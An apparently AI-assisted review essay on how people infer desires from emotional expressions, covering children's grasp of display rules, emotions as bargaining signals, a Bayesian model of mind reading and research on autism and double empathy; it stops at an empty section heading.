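Children in Britain and Japan seem to learn to distinguish real from apparent emotion at a similar age. A 1988 study by Gardner, Harris and two Japanese colleagues, included in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, repeated the 1986 research with Japanese children aged four and six. The six-year-olds could make the distinction, as the British six-year-olds had. Joshi and MacLean (1994), in *Indian and English Children's Understanding of the Distinction*, tested 48 children in Bombay and 48 in Oxford, half of them preschoolers. The younger Indian girls did better than English girls of the same age, which suggests that upbringing can help children learn the distinction earlier.

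Children's facial expressions differ between cultures before they start school. *Yucatec Maya Children's Responding to Emotional Challenge* (Brady, Shneidman and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of preschoolers' reactions to disappointment. Chinese and Japanese children made more neutral faces than American children but reported more negative emotion, so an observer relying on their faces would have misjudged which children felt worse.

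Brady and colleagues studied 42 children in three Maya villages in Mexico. Adults there expect people to hide negative emotions so well that nobody can infer them, and regard happiness as the normal state. In earlier research, Maya adults describing photographs of faces often called the smiling ones "normal" and the neutral ones "happy". An outsider might therefore think a villager with a still face is indifferent when other villagers think the person is content.

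Each child ranked five toys and expected to receive the favourite, but the envelope they were given contained the least favourite, which was broken. The experimenter then left the child alone with it for about a minute. Children aged 6 to 8 showed displeasure, such as pouting or complaining, in an average of 16 per cent of the ten-second intervals, compared with 2 per cent for those aged 9 to 11. Brady and colleagues conclude that the children were following Maya display rules and that the older ones followed them more closely.

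The children may not have minded much. The researchers asked how they felt only after they had received the right toy, and a measure of sympathetic arousal did not change when they opened the envelope. The children also had no audience except a camera, so any rule they were following applied in private. When the researchers asked whether it was better to show or hide each of five emotions, the younger children's answers did not differ from chance, so if they were restraining themselves, they were following a rule they could not yet state. The older children agreed only that it was better to show happiness.

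### Wanting someone to believe it

Michelle plans to keep her face still so that her cousin will think she isn't sad. To understand this, a child has to consider what one person thinks about another person's thoughts, which psychologists call second-order reasoning. In a well-known test, John and Mary each find out separately that an ice-cream van has moved, but John doesn't know that Mary has heard. The child has to say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream.

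Wu and Schulz review the evidence that this ability helps children understand masks. Banerjee and Yuill found that children who did better on a second-order test also better understood self-protective masks like Michelle's. Naito and Seki later found the same for polite masks. These correlations don't show that one ability produces the other, since language skills probably help with both kinds of test.

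Psychologists disagree about whether polite masks require second-order reasoning. A boy may smile at his grandmother's present because he has learned that frowns upset her, without considering what she will think he feels. Michelle has to consider what her cousin will think she feels, because her mask works only if her cousin believes something false. That could explain why Gnepp and Hess found that children understood polite masks better than self-protective ones. But Misailidi (2006), in *Young children's display rule knowledge*, tested 72 preschoolers on both kinds, and Wu and Schulz cite this study as evidence against a difference in understanding.

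### Tom, Bryan and the Tigers

In most of this research, the experimenter tells the child what a character feels and asks how the character will look. Wu and Schulz instead showed children two conflicting expressions and asked what the characters wanted, so the children had to use inverse appraisal on someone who was masking.

In one story, Tom goes to a basketball game between the Tigers and the Lions. He supports one of the teams, and his childhood friend Bryan plays for one of them, but the child being tested doesn't know which in either case. The Tigers win. Afterwards, Tom passes Bryan in a locker room too noisy for them to talk, and smiles at him. As soon as Bryan can't see him, Tom looks sad. The child then has to say which team Tom supports and which team Bryan plays for.

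Tom's private sadness suggests that he supports the Lions. His smile suggests that Bryan plays for the Tigers, since Tom would have no reason to fake delight in front of a player who had just lost. Bryan's face never appears, so Tom's false smile is the only evidence about him. Each child also heard a story with different characters in which the sad face was public and the happy face was private.

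The first experiment tested 32 children aged 7 to 10, who saw the public face first. The second tested 32 children aged 5 to 8, who saw the private face first. Wu and Schulz report significance tests instead of percentages, but readers can calculate the percentage of correct answers from them. Each row of the table covers 16 children, and guessing would give 50 per cent correct.

| Face shown first | Age | Correct about Tom | Correct about Bryan |
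|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7–8 | 44% | 50% |
| Public | 9–10 | 78% | 81% |
| Private | 5–6 | 50% | 59% |
| Private | 7–8 | 78% | 81% |

Only the scores of 78 and 81 per cent are significantly better than guessing. The order of the faces made a large difference to seven- and eight-year-olds. Wu and Schulz suggest that children who saw the public face first had to reinterpret it later, whereas those who saw the private face first already knew how Tom felt when he smiled at Bryan.

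On the same tests, seven of the 16 younger children who saw the public face first misjudged the character in Tom's position in both stories. Only about four would have done so by guessing. A child who believed the public face would give these answers, so some of the children may have believed it, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

Wu and Schulz's later paper, *Understanding Social Display Rules*, reports five experiments with a total of 211 children aged 7 to 10. It concludes that even seven-year-olds can infer both characters' desires. These experiments provide a much firmer basis than groups of 16.

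How the children work out Bryan's team is less certain. Wu and Schulz argue that the children must reason about what Tom thinks Bryan wants. But in both 2017 experiments, Tom always changes his expression, so he and Bryan always want opposite results. A child who worked out Tom's team could get Bryan's right by naming the other one. She would have to realise that the two friends support different teams, but not necessarily why Tom smiled.

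### What a mask reveals about its audience

Whatever method the children used, the inference is sound. If displays depend on who is watching, as the repaired likelihood allows, then a display is also evidence about the person watching. Suppose a new employee hears her colleagues praise a proposal in front of the director, then sees them roll their eyes in the corridor. She learns that they dislike the proposal and that the director probably likes it, even if he didn't react during the meeting.

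She learns only what her colleagues believe about the director, and they may be wrong. If people in their position judge his opinion correctly nine times out of ten, she can't be more than 90 per cent sure of it without other evidence. Tom could be mistaken in the same way, since he and Bryan seldom see each other now.

Observers also learn nothing about the audience from a mask if they already know what the audience wants. A guest who smiles at a dish he dislikes shows that he thinks his host would like him to enjoy it, but that is already obvious. Tom's smile is useful because nobody has said which team Bryan plays for.

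Before inferring that an audience wants to see a faked emotion, an observer has to know that the person is faking it to please that audience rather than to protect himself from it. If Michelle manages to look cheerful, it doesn't follow that her cousin wants her to be happy, since the cousin may enjoy teasing her. The man who frowned at a carpet to bring down the price showed the seller the opposite of what the seller hoped to see.

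### When children take faces at their word

Children can infer desires from sincere reactions long before they can make sense of Tom's two faces. By 18 months, they can tell that someone else wants something different from what they want themselves. Another study, *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), tested 122 children with an average age of five. They could work out what a character wanted when her expression stayed positive or negative throughout. Yet the five- and six-year-olds who saw Tom did no better than chance at working out what he wanted. They presumably knew that people smile when they get what they want, but not which of his faces to apply this to.

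The ability to choose between cues seems to develop at about this age. Stein (2026), in *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning*, taught 180 children aged five to ten to sort an alien's emotional displays into two categories, which they could do either by considering all the cues or by relying on the most predictive one. Between five and about eight, children increasingly relied on the most predictive cue. In Tom's story, the most predictive cue is the face he makes when Bryan can't see him, and a child can recognise it as the better evidence only if she pays attention to who is watching.

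Older children still have trouble telling real from apparent emotion when they see only a face and no audience. *Children can discriminate the authenticity of happy but not sad or fearful facial expressions* tested 8- to 12-year-olds with photographs of people who had reported whether they felt the emotion. The children could tell genuine happiness from posed, though less well than adults, and they did not improve between 8 and 12. They could not tell genuine sadness or fear from posed, although adults could for sadness.

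The children appeared to judge only by intensity, treating stronger expressions as more genuine. This worked for the happy photographs because the genuine smiles were stronger than the posed ones, but the genuine sad and fearful expressions were not. A child who follows this rule knows that faces can mislead, but she will still believe a guest who beams at a present he dislikes and doubt one whose faint smile is sincere.

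## Emotional displays as signals in bargaining and cooperation

A guest who beams at a present he dislikes is smiling for the giver's benefit. If he tried to look pleased but let some disappointment slip, she would learn from that too, but against his wishes. She should treat these two displays differently. Disappointment slips out at a rate that depends largely on how well he controls his face, so she could learn that rate from experience and rely on it. But how often he beams depends on what he expects her to do in response. If he finds that she buys him more of whatever he beams at, he may stop beaming at presents he dislikes, and her estimate of how often he does so will be wrong.

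Küster, in *Hidden tears and scrambled joy*, argues that being easy to read can be a disadvantage. For example, a careless look of fear may show a rival that someone will give up food without a fight. He therefore expects evolution to have weakened the link between feelings and facial expressions, and he cites Fridlund's claim that obvious leakage of emotion should have disappeared. People in Porter and ten Brinke's experiments did leak emotion, but observers rarely noticed, roughly as Küster's argument would predict.

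Economists have studied what can make a message believable when the sender may gain by misleading. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) imagine a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer. If she calmly says she won't accept less than the list price, her statement is cheap talk, because it costs nothing and doesn't bind her. She could instead take the house off the market for a month. This would be a costly signal, because a seller who needs the money urgently would lose more by waiting than one who is happy to stay. Or she could sign a contract to pay her brother a fortune if she sells below the list price. The contract would be a commitment device, because it changes what she will do later.

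Cheap talk can still influence people. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note that strangers who have broken someone's trust often regain it with promises and apologies. But a buyer has good reason to doubt a seller's words, since a bluffing seller would say the same thing.

### How a temper could pay

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. A general who burns the bridges behind his army cannot retreat, which may persuade the enemy to retreat instead. Two other economists, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), applied this idea to emotions. An enraged seller might walk away from a profitable deal, so a buyer who sees her rage may raise his offer. Collins explains in *Emotions* that guilt could support promises in the same way. If someone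 would feel too guilty to cheat, other people can safely trust him.

The argument has three premises:

1. Some emotions make people act against their immediate interest.
2. Other people can tell in advance who is prone to these emotions.
3. They treat such people well enough to outweigh the cost of carrying out threats and keeping promises.

If all three are true, a person can benefit from having an emotion even though the acts it causes look irrational.

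Experiments with the ultimatum game support the first premise. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject offers of less than half, even though accepting would leave them richer. *Predictably Angry* tested whether anger accompanies these refusals and whether other people can predict them. The researchers photographed responders before telling them about the game. They later showed observers pairs of photographs, each pairing someone who had rejected a low offer with someone who had accepted one. Observers identified the rejecters somewhat more often than chance, and responders who were angrier at low offers were more likely to reject them. But the photographs were taken before any offer was made, so observers must have used some cue other than anger at the offer, such as signs of temperament.

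Cooperation also seems to be partly predictable. In 1993, Robert Frank and his colleagues let strangers talk for up to half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After talking, players predicted each other's choices better than chance, but they may have relied on each other's words rather than faces.

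Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment that measured facial expressions during such conversations. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles had the Duchenne marker. But players who received more smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate. Reed and DeScioli suggest that these recipients may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. The second possibility would undermine the third premise, because being recognisably cooperative benefits a person only if it leads others to cooperate or to choose that person as a partner.

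### When a scowl stays honest

People may imitate a temper even if others can recognise a real one. Collins quotes President Nixon on his "Madman Theory", a plan to make the North Vietnamese think he might do anything to end the war. A simple version of the ultimatum game shows what stops such imitation from making displays of temper worthless.

Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide, and a responder scowls and demands $7. The proposer can offer $7 or $5. A committed responder is angry enough to refuse $5, while a calm one would accept it. If faking a scowl has no downside and proposers sometimes give in, every calm responder will scowl too, because he will get at least $5 either way. The proposer then can't use a scowl to judge whether a responder would refuse $5.

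Now suppose that scowling has a cost and that proposers offer $7 to anyone who scowls. A calm responder gains $2 by faking, so he will refrain only if scowling costs him more than $2. A committed responder who doesn't scowl will be offered $5, refuse it and get nothing, so scowling is worthwhile for him if it costs less than $7. Scowling reliably signals commitment when both conditions hold. They can hold even if scowling costs everyone the same amount, say $3, because a committed responder has more to lose by looking calm.

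A $3 scowl would be an honest signal of a temper, but the temper would not be worth having, because the committed responder would end up with $4 and a calm one with $5. For Robert Frank's argument to work in this game, a scowl has to cost less than $2 when it is real and more than $2 when it is fake.

People who fake an emotion may lose out partly because they get caught. Suppose scowling has no penalty in itself, but a proposer who thinks a scowl is fake takes offence and offers only $3. A calm responder will accept this, and a committed one will refuse it. The table shows what each responder earns on average from two kinds of proposer. The average judge, who is as accurate as the charity's average interviewer, catches 47 per cent of fake scowls and doubts 39 per cent of real ones. The skilled judge, who is as accurate as the charity's skilled interviewers, catches 90 per cent and doubts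 10 per cent.

| Proposer | Calm responder, no scowl | Calm responder, fake scowl | Committed responder, real scowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | $5.00 | $5.12 | $4.27 |
| Skilled judge | $5.00 | $3.40 | $6.30 |

If proposers are average judges, faking anger pays slightly and having a real temper doesn't pay at all. This would reverse only if proposers caught more than half of the fake scowls and doubted fewer than two in seven of the real ones. Robert Frank's second premise therefore holds only if people judge anger better than they usually judge lies. But they may not have to judge anger from faces. Someone who has refused $5 in front of witnesses has a reputation for having a temper, and a calm person can get that reputation only by giving up $5 too.

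### Why some fakers survive

A display can remain useful even if some people fake it successfully. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responders are committed and 800 are calm, and 200 of the calm ones are good enough actors to fake a scowl for less than $2. Half of all scowls are then fake. If a proposer offers $7 to someone who scowls, he keeps $3. If he offers $5, he keeps $5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $2.50. He should therefore offer $7, even though he knows the scowl is as likely to be fake as real.

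The scowl is now weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability that a responder is committed from 20 to 50 per cent, and anyone who doesn't scowl is certainly calm. If more than 300 calm responders faked a scowl, proposers would do better to ignore it. Faking would then stop working, and some of the fakers would give up.

A proposer who gives in to a scowl may be unsure whether the responder would refuse $5 and think it too risky to find out. So an onlooker who sees that people who look angry get their way cannot infer that their anger is usually real.

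### Anger at the bargaining table

Anger often wins concessions in real negotiations. In a 2004 study by van Kleef and colleagues, people who thought their opponent was angry tended to demand less and concede more. In *Emotional Perception for Updating Agents' Beliefs*, Alfonso, Pynadath and colleagues add that people who saw a happy opponent did the opposite. The usual explanation is a kind of inverse appraisal, in which a negotiator takes anger at an offer to mean it falls far short of what the other person wants.

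Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, found in two experiments that anger won larger concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. In the first, participants read about a negotiator who was or wasn't angry. In the second, pairs negotiated face to face after the researchers had advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion. The second experiment suggested that anger worked by making the negotiator seem tough. The results fit the commitment theory, since a buyer with another house to choose from has little reason to care how stubborn the seller is. However, the negotiators who showed anger were following advice, so the second experiment also shows that a deliberate display can succeed.

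Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) reports that Sinaceur, Margaret Neale and their colleagues found anger less effective than a simple threat. This raises the question of whether an angry face adds anything to a threat.

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) tested whether an angry face changes what people offer in bargaining. Humintell's *Body Language in Negotiation* gives the online study's sample as more than 870 people. Participants were proposers in an ultimatum game with one dollar at stake. Before making an offer, each read the responder's written demand, for either half the money or 70 per cent, and watched a short video of the responder looking angry or neutral. The angry face raised offers only when the demand was for 70 per cent. Proposers already had reason to believe that someone would refuse less than half, so the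 angry face seems to have raised offers by making a doubtful threat more credible. Intimidation alone should have raised offers in both cases.

Reed and DeScioli found the same pattern with sadness. In a fishing game, participants gave about 17 fish to a partner who said she had lost her catch and looked sad, compared with 11 if she looked neutral. When the experimenter confirmed the loss, her expression made no difference. More participants trusted a scout's warning of approaching warriors when the scout looked frightened (39 per cent) than when the scout looked neutral (25 per cent). Looking frightened did not significantly help a merchant who claimed there was no stolen gold in his cart.

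*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* concludes that angry faces are honest signals, but its experiment shows only that people believe them. The "responder" was an actress trained to look angry, and she made no decision about the money. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, Reed explains that faces are believable because they are harder to control than words. Yet the actress controlled hers well enough to raise offers. To show that anger is an honest signal, researchers would have to film real responders and check whether the angry ones are more likely to refuse offers.

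Faking anger unconvincingly can work less well than showing no emotion. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) compared negotiators who showed no emotion with others who faked anger by surface acting. People who faced the fakers made higher demands, apparently because they trusted them less. Deep acting lowered demands. This backlash is the kind of penalty the scowl game needs, but it falls only on people who fake badly. A negotiator who succeeds at deep acting may be hard to classify as a faker, since she might now be angry enough to carry out her threat.

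Whether anger works also depends on the audience's norms. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Effect of anger on negotiations depends on cultural context* that Hajo Adam and colleagues found that anger backfired with American students of East Asian ancestry. ScienceBlog describes a follow-up in which the researchers first told participants whether expressing anger was acceptable. Asian and Asian American participants conceded more to an angry opponent if they had been told it was acceptable, and European Americans were less likely to concede if they had been told it wasn't. People can therefore interpret the same expression of anger as determination or as bad manners.

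### Smiles and regret in a social dilemma

In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had 40 participants play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a computer-animated character called Ethan. He always defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. One version of Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful when he had defected and the participant had cooperated. The other version did the reverse. Participants cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the first version and 24 per cent with the second, although both followed the same strategy. They were responding to what his expressions implied about the outcomes he wanted.

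The second experiment asked 926 people to imagine a first round with Ethan and rate how likely he was to cooperate next, from 1 to 7. He reacted with a facial expression, a typed comment, both or neither. For joy the comment was "I like this outcome", and for regret it was that he disliked the outcome and blamed himself. The average ratings were:

| Outcome and Ethan's reaction | Face only | Text only | Both | No reaction |
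|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| Ethan exploited participant, joy | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| Ethan exploited participant, regret | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |

Ethan's smile made people expect more cooperation from him after both players had cooperated, but it made no difference after he had exploited them, perhaps because they already assumed he was pleased with himself. Three further experiments support the view that people first infer how Ethan appraised the outcome, including whether it suited his goals and whom he blamed for it, and then infer what he will do.

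The typed comments had much the same effect as the faces. This counts somewhat against the idea that people trust faces because they are hard to fake, since anyone can type "I like this outcome". Participants seem to have treated Ethan's expressions as statements and believed both the expressions and the typed comments.

### The 2025 model

Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025), turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. The model describes how much a player cares about a partner with an angle, θ, known as social value orientation. The value of an outcome to the player is:

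U(θ) = cos θ × (own points) + sin θ × (partner's points)

At 0° the player cares only about his own points, and at 45° he cares equally about both players' points. An observer estimates the angle from what the player chooses and how he reacts:

p(θ | choice, display, outcome) ∝ p(choice | θ) p(display | θ, outcome) p(θ)

The last term is the player's initial reputation. For the display term, the model rescales the values of the four possible outcomes so that they are positive and add to one. The probability of joy after mutual cooperation, or after exploiting the partner, is the value of that outcome divided by the value of the player's favourite outcome. The probability of regret is one minus the probability of joy. An unselfish player will therefore probably smile when both cooperate and look sorry when he has exploited the partner.

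Terada and colleagues compared the model with data from *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021). In that experiment, 711 people each played 20 rounds with a partner who had a good, bad or unknown reputation. The partner followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy and showed cooperative, competitive or neutral expressions. The model's estimates of the partner's angle correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of the partner's reputation. Its predictions of the partner's cooperation correlated at 0.42 with what participants expected in the last round.

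These correlations mean the model accounts for about 13 and 18 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. Terada and colleagues say the model partly captures how people combine choices with expressions, but they report no comparison with a model that ignores expressions. Both the model and the participants expected more cooperation from generous partners, so the partners' choices alone might explain much of the agreement. The researchers also derived the display term from theory and did not check it against anyone's real feelings.

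### A partner who knows how he is being read

The display term has a more serious weakness if the partner knows about it. Suppose Bob thinks Carl is equally likely to be generous or selfish. He assumes that generous partners defect in 30 per cent of rounds and selfish ones in 70 per cent. He also assumes that generous partners look sorry 80 per cent of the time after exploiting someone, and selfish ones 20 per cent.

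Carl is selfish and knows what Bob assumes. He defects whenever Bob cooperates, then looks sorry. Each defection multiplies Bob's odds that Carl is generous by 3/7, and each look of regret multiplies them by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 12/7. After five such defections, Bob is 94 per cent sure Carl is generous. If Bob knew that selfish partners look sorry as often as generous ones, he would ignore the regret and put the probability at 1.4 per cent.

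The 2025 model can make Bob's mistake. In one of Terada and colleagues' games, the partner defects in the fourth round and looks regretful, and the model shifts back towards judging the partner generous. In their simulations, extortionate partners who showed cooperative emotions also seemed more generous.

People might make the same mistake at first. In the 2014 experiment, a single look of regret after exploitation raised the average rating of Ethan's likely cooperation from 3.21 to 4.63. People may learn to discount such expressions in longer games. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, found that expressions influenced how people treated generous partners but not how they treated extortionists. People may still think a little better of an extortionist who looks sorry, without changing how they treat him.

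Bob could improve his formula by including Carl's purpose in the display term. But if Carl realises that Bob now distrusts a sorry face, he may apologise in words instead, and Bob will have to adjust again. Bob would learn more from an apology that requires Carl to give something up, such as letting Bob take the larger share in the next round, because a selfish partner would mind this more than a generous one would.

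### When reactions earn rewards

Carl fakes regret because Bob's conclusions affect how many points Carl gets. People have the same incentive whenever an observer rewards or punishes them according to how they react. Alfonso and colleagues give the example of a software agent acting as a boss, who tells a worker he is fired and watches his face to find out whether he loves his work. The boss initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he does. Their method gives more weight to the worker's expression when it conflicts with what the boss expected. If bosses were known to reinstate people who seemed heartbroken, workers who didn't care about the job would have a reason to look heartbroken, and the most surprising reactions would mislead the method most easily.

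People sometimes gain by hiding a reaction, as when a buyer frowns at a carpet he wants so that the seller will lower the price. An observer therefore has to know which reaction would benefit the person she is watching, and cannot correct for incentives just by discounting every display.

Exaggeration does the most harm when only some people do it. Suppose a manager gives an assignment to whichever of two employees looks keener. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first employee's desire for it is 6 and the second's is 4. If both exaggerate by three points, the manager sees 9 and 7 and still chooses the employee who wants it more. If only the second exaggerates, the manager sees 6 and 7 and chooses the wrong one. The first employee loses the assignment by being honest, so she has a reason to exaggerate next time.

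The manager could observe their reactions before they know that anything depends on those reactions, but this will work only until they find out. He could also ask each of them to give up another attractive assignment in exchange. This trade would be worse for someone feigning enthusiasm than for someone who felt it, provided that both value the other assignment about equally.

De Melo and colleagues advise that a machine should use context to interpret a person's smile, rather than simply treat it as a reward. That context includes what the person expects the machine to do next. If the machine repeats whatever makes people smile, someone may smile at a mediocre suggestion to avoid a worse one. A machine that doesn't account for this motive will infer that the person liked the suggestion.

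These incentives are weaker when the observer and the person she is watching want the same thing. If a cook only wants to make what her friend enjoys, he has little reason to deceive her, unless he is worried about her feelings. If she convinces him that criticism won't hurt her, she may learn more by asking what he thought of the soup than by studying his face, even though his answer is cheap talk.

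## Autism, alexithymia and facial difference

The cook's friend wants her to know what he thinks of the soup, but she may misread his face because it doesn't express his reaction the way she expects. This can happen in four ways.

A person may show feelings with different facial movements from most people's. If a man purses his lips when he is pleased with his soup, an observer will probably think he dislikes it. Once she knows about the habit, she can learn as much from his face as from anyone else's.

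A person may make the usual facial expressions only weakly, as a reserved guest might. An observer will then read too much into a blank look, but can still trust a smile.

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. If someone asks a man with alexithymia how a bowl of soup makes him feel, his answer may be no clearer than his facial expression, but he may still know that he wants another bowl.

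Or he may be unable to move his face, for instance because of paralysis. An immobile face looks the same whether he loves the soup or hates it, so it is no evidence either way.

He isn't pretending in any of these cases. But some autistic people camouflage, which means they deliberately hide autistic traits by imitating the behaviour that others expect. If a friend has taught himself to smile at whatever people serve him, the cook will tend to overestimate how much he likes her food, as she would with the polite guest.

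### How autistic expressions differ

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and involves repetitive behaviour or narrow, intense interests. According to *Positive, negative, neutral—or unknown?*, the current diagnostic criteria include a lack of facial expressions. Some difference in facial expression between autistic and non-autistic groups is therefore built into the diagnosis.

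A 2018 meta-analysis combined 39 studies of 684 autistic people and 674 comparison participants. The table gives the average differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a randomly chosen autistic participant would score lower than a randomly chosen comparison participant, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

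| Feature of the expression | Average difference | Chance that the autistic participant scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the social situation | −1.27 | 81% |
| Quality (how natural it looks) | −1.03 | 77% |
| Automatic mimicry of other faces | −0.55 | 65% |
| Frequency or duration | −0.38 | 61% |
| Accuracy when posing an emotion | −0.33 | 59% |
| Intensity | −0.06 (not significant) | 52% |

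Autistic participants' expressions were somewhat rarer or briefer than other people's but about as strong. They differed more in how natural and fitting they looked to raters, which suggests that the difference is due more to an unusual pattern of movement than to weak movement. However, a rater who finds a smile awkward may still recognise it as a smile, so these ratings don't show how often people misread autistic faces.

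The difference also varied a lot between studies. Across all measures, it was 0.73 standard deviations in studies of autistic people with intellectual disabilities and 0.20 in studies of those with intellectual ability in the normal range. It was smaller when researchers asked people to make an expression (0.16) than when expressions arose without instructions (0.38). These comparisons mix different measures, so they are only a rough guide.

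In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record the facial movements of 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults as they posed anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while speaking. They then transferred the movements to a standard computer-generated face so that differences in face shape would not affect the results. To show anger, the autistic participants lowered their eyebrows less and used their mouths more than the non-autistic participants did. To show sadness, they tended to raise the upper lip more. Their silent happy expressions had smaller smiles and less movement around the eyes.

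An observer who looks for crinkled eyes would therefore tend to doubt the autistic participants' smiles more than the others', although both groups were posing. But Girard and colleagues found that smaller smiles raise the cheeks less anyway. Keating and colleagues did not test whether observers misread these faces.

### How others read autistic faces

In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) showed observers photographs of 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions. The observers, 14 autistic and 13 non-autistic, saw each face for 0.8 seconds and chose one of the six emotions. They identified 54 per cent of the non-autistic expressions and 51 per cent of the autistic ones, where guessing would give 17 per cent.

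The difference was small overall but seemed larger for happiness. When people posed without further instructions, non-autistic observers recognised 88 per cent of the non-autistic happy faces and 67 per cent of the autistic ones. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap is really larger for happiness than for other emotions. Observers were equally confident about both groups, so they did not realise they should be more careful with autistic faces.

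Asking people to pose so that the experimenter could guess the emotion, or letting them watch themselves on a screen, made their expressions easier to recognise. Both changes helped the two groups about equally, so the autistic participants did not seem to lack interest in communicating or awareness of their own movements.

Tsang's *Where did the Double Empathy Theory Come From?* describes a 2016 study by Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues that was closer to everyday life. The researchers filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to different situations, then asked non-autistic observers to guess what each person was reacting to. The observers generally found this harder when the person was autistic.

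People who are hard to read may be liked less. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, used videos from the 2016 study in which the experimenter had greeted people in a distinctive way. New observers rated the autistic people less favourably. In two experiments, people whose reactions were easier to interpret were also rated more favourably, whatever their diagnosis (correlations of 0.58 and 0.63). Something else, such as how relaxed a person looked, might explain both how easy they were to read and how favourably they were rated.

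First impressions of autistic adults are also poor in other settings. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, presented mock auditions for a television show in five formats. According to *The role of interpersonal synchrony in forming impressions*, observers rated the autistic adults less positively from sound recordings, silent videos, videos with sound and still pictures, but not from transcripts. Observers were therefore reacting to how the autistic adults looked and sounded rather than to what they said. Results for children are less clear. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* cites research in which children aged 6 to 9 were less keen to befriend autistic children even when they had only a transcript.

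These are judgements of character, not of what someone wants. But they can make mistakes about what someone wants last longer, because a person who avoids a colleague for seeming awkward won't learn what that colleague looks like when he is pleased.

### Double empathy

Psychologists have usually attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to the autistic person's poor understanding of others. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that the failure is mutual, because people with very different experiences and ways of expressing themselves find it hard to understand each other. He called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". If he is right, non-autistic people should also misread autistic people, and two autistic people should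 misunderstand each other less often.

The studies of non-autistic observers support the first prediction, but the evidence on the second is mixed. *The social self* describes an experiment in which autistic people passed information to each other as well as non-autistic people did, while mixed pairs did worse. Crompton and colleagues (2025), however, found no such disadvantage for mixed groups in a larger replication with 311 adults.

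The evidence is better for rapport. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, had 36 groups of four build a tower together for five minutes. The all-autistic groups found this more enjoyable and friendly than the mixed groups did. Autistic participants reported less rapport with non-autistic people, but non-autistic participants reported similar rapport with both.

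Autistic and non-autistic people may also show rapport differently. A 2025 review, *Communication in Autistic Adults*, reports that non-autistic pairs get on better when they look at each other and give small signs of listening, such as nodding, but that autistic pairs get on better with less of both. A non-autistic observer could therefore mistake a conversation that two autistic people are enjoying for a strained one.

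But people can get on well without reading each other's faces correctly. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) found that autistic and non-autistic people both said they understood their own group better, but it surveyed only their beliefs. Brewer and colleagues tested recognition and found that autistic observers were no better at identifying emotions in autistic faces than in non-autistic ones. They did better with pictures of themselves, scoring 63 per cent compared with 50 per cent for other autistic people, although this comparison covers only about six people. Brewer and colleagues conclude that autistic expressions vary from person to person and do not follow a shared autistic pattern. Keating and colleagues write that autistic and non-autistic faces may be "speaking a different language", but on this evidence autistic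 people may not share a single language.

Livingston and colleagues criticise the theory in *The double empathy problem* (2024). They argue that it is poorly defined and that researchers confuse it with other ideas, so it is unclear which results would support or contradict it. In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, published in The Conversation, they add that it neglects the neuroscience of empathy, and that research on it has focused on autism without considering other differences, such as gender. They warn that applying it too early, for instance in clinics, could harm autistic people.

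*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the older theory has the same faults. One review found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. Researchers often assess empathy by behaviour such as eye contact, which autistic people may not use to show it. These are good reasons to hold both theories to the same standard, but faults in the older theory are not evidence for the newer one.

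Bollen and van Grunsven also offer an explanation for studies in which autistic people have trouble understanding each other. Autistic people grow up among non-autistic people and learn their norms, so they may camouflage even with each other. This is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away any result that counts against the theory, as they can with display rules and imagined audiences. To test it, they would need to measure camouflaging and check whether autistic people understand each other better when they camouflage less.

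There is therefore strong evidence for the theory's claim that non-autistic people contribute to the misunderstanding. There is much less evidence that being autistic helps someone read another autistic person's face.

### Autism or alexithymia

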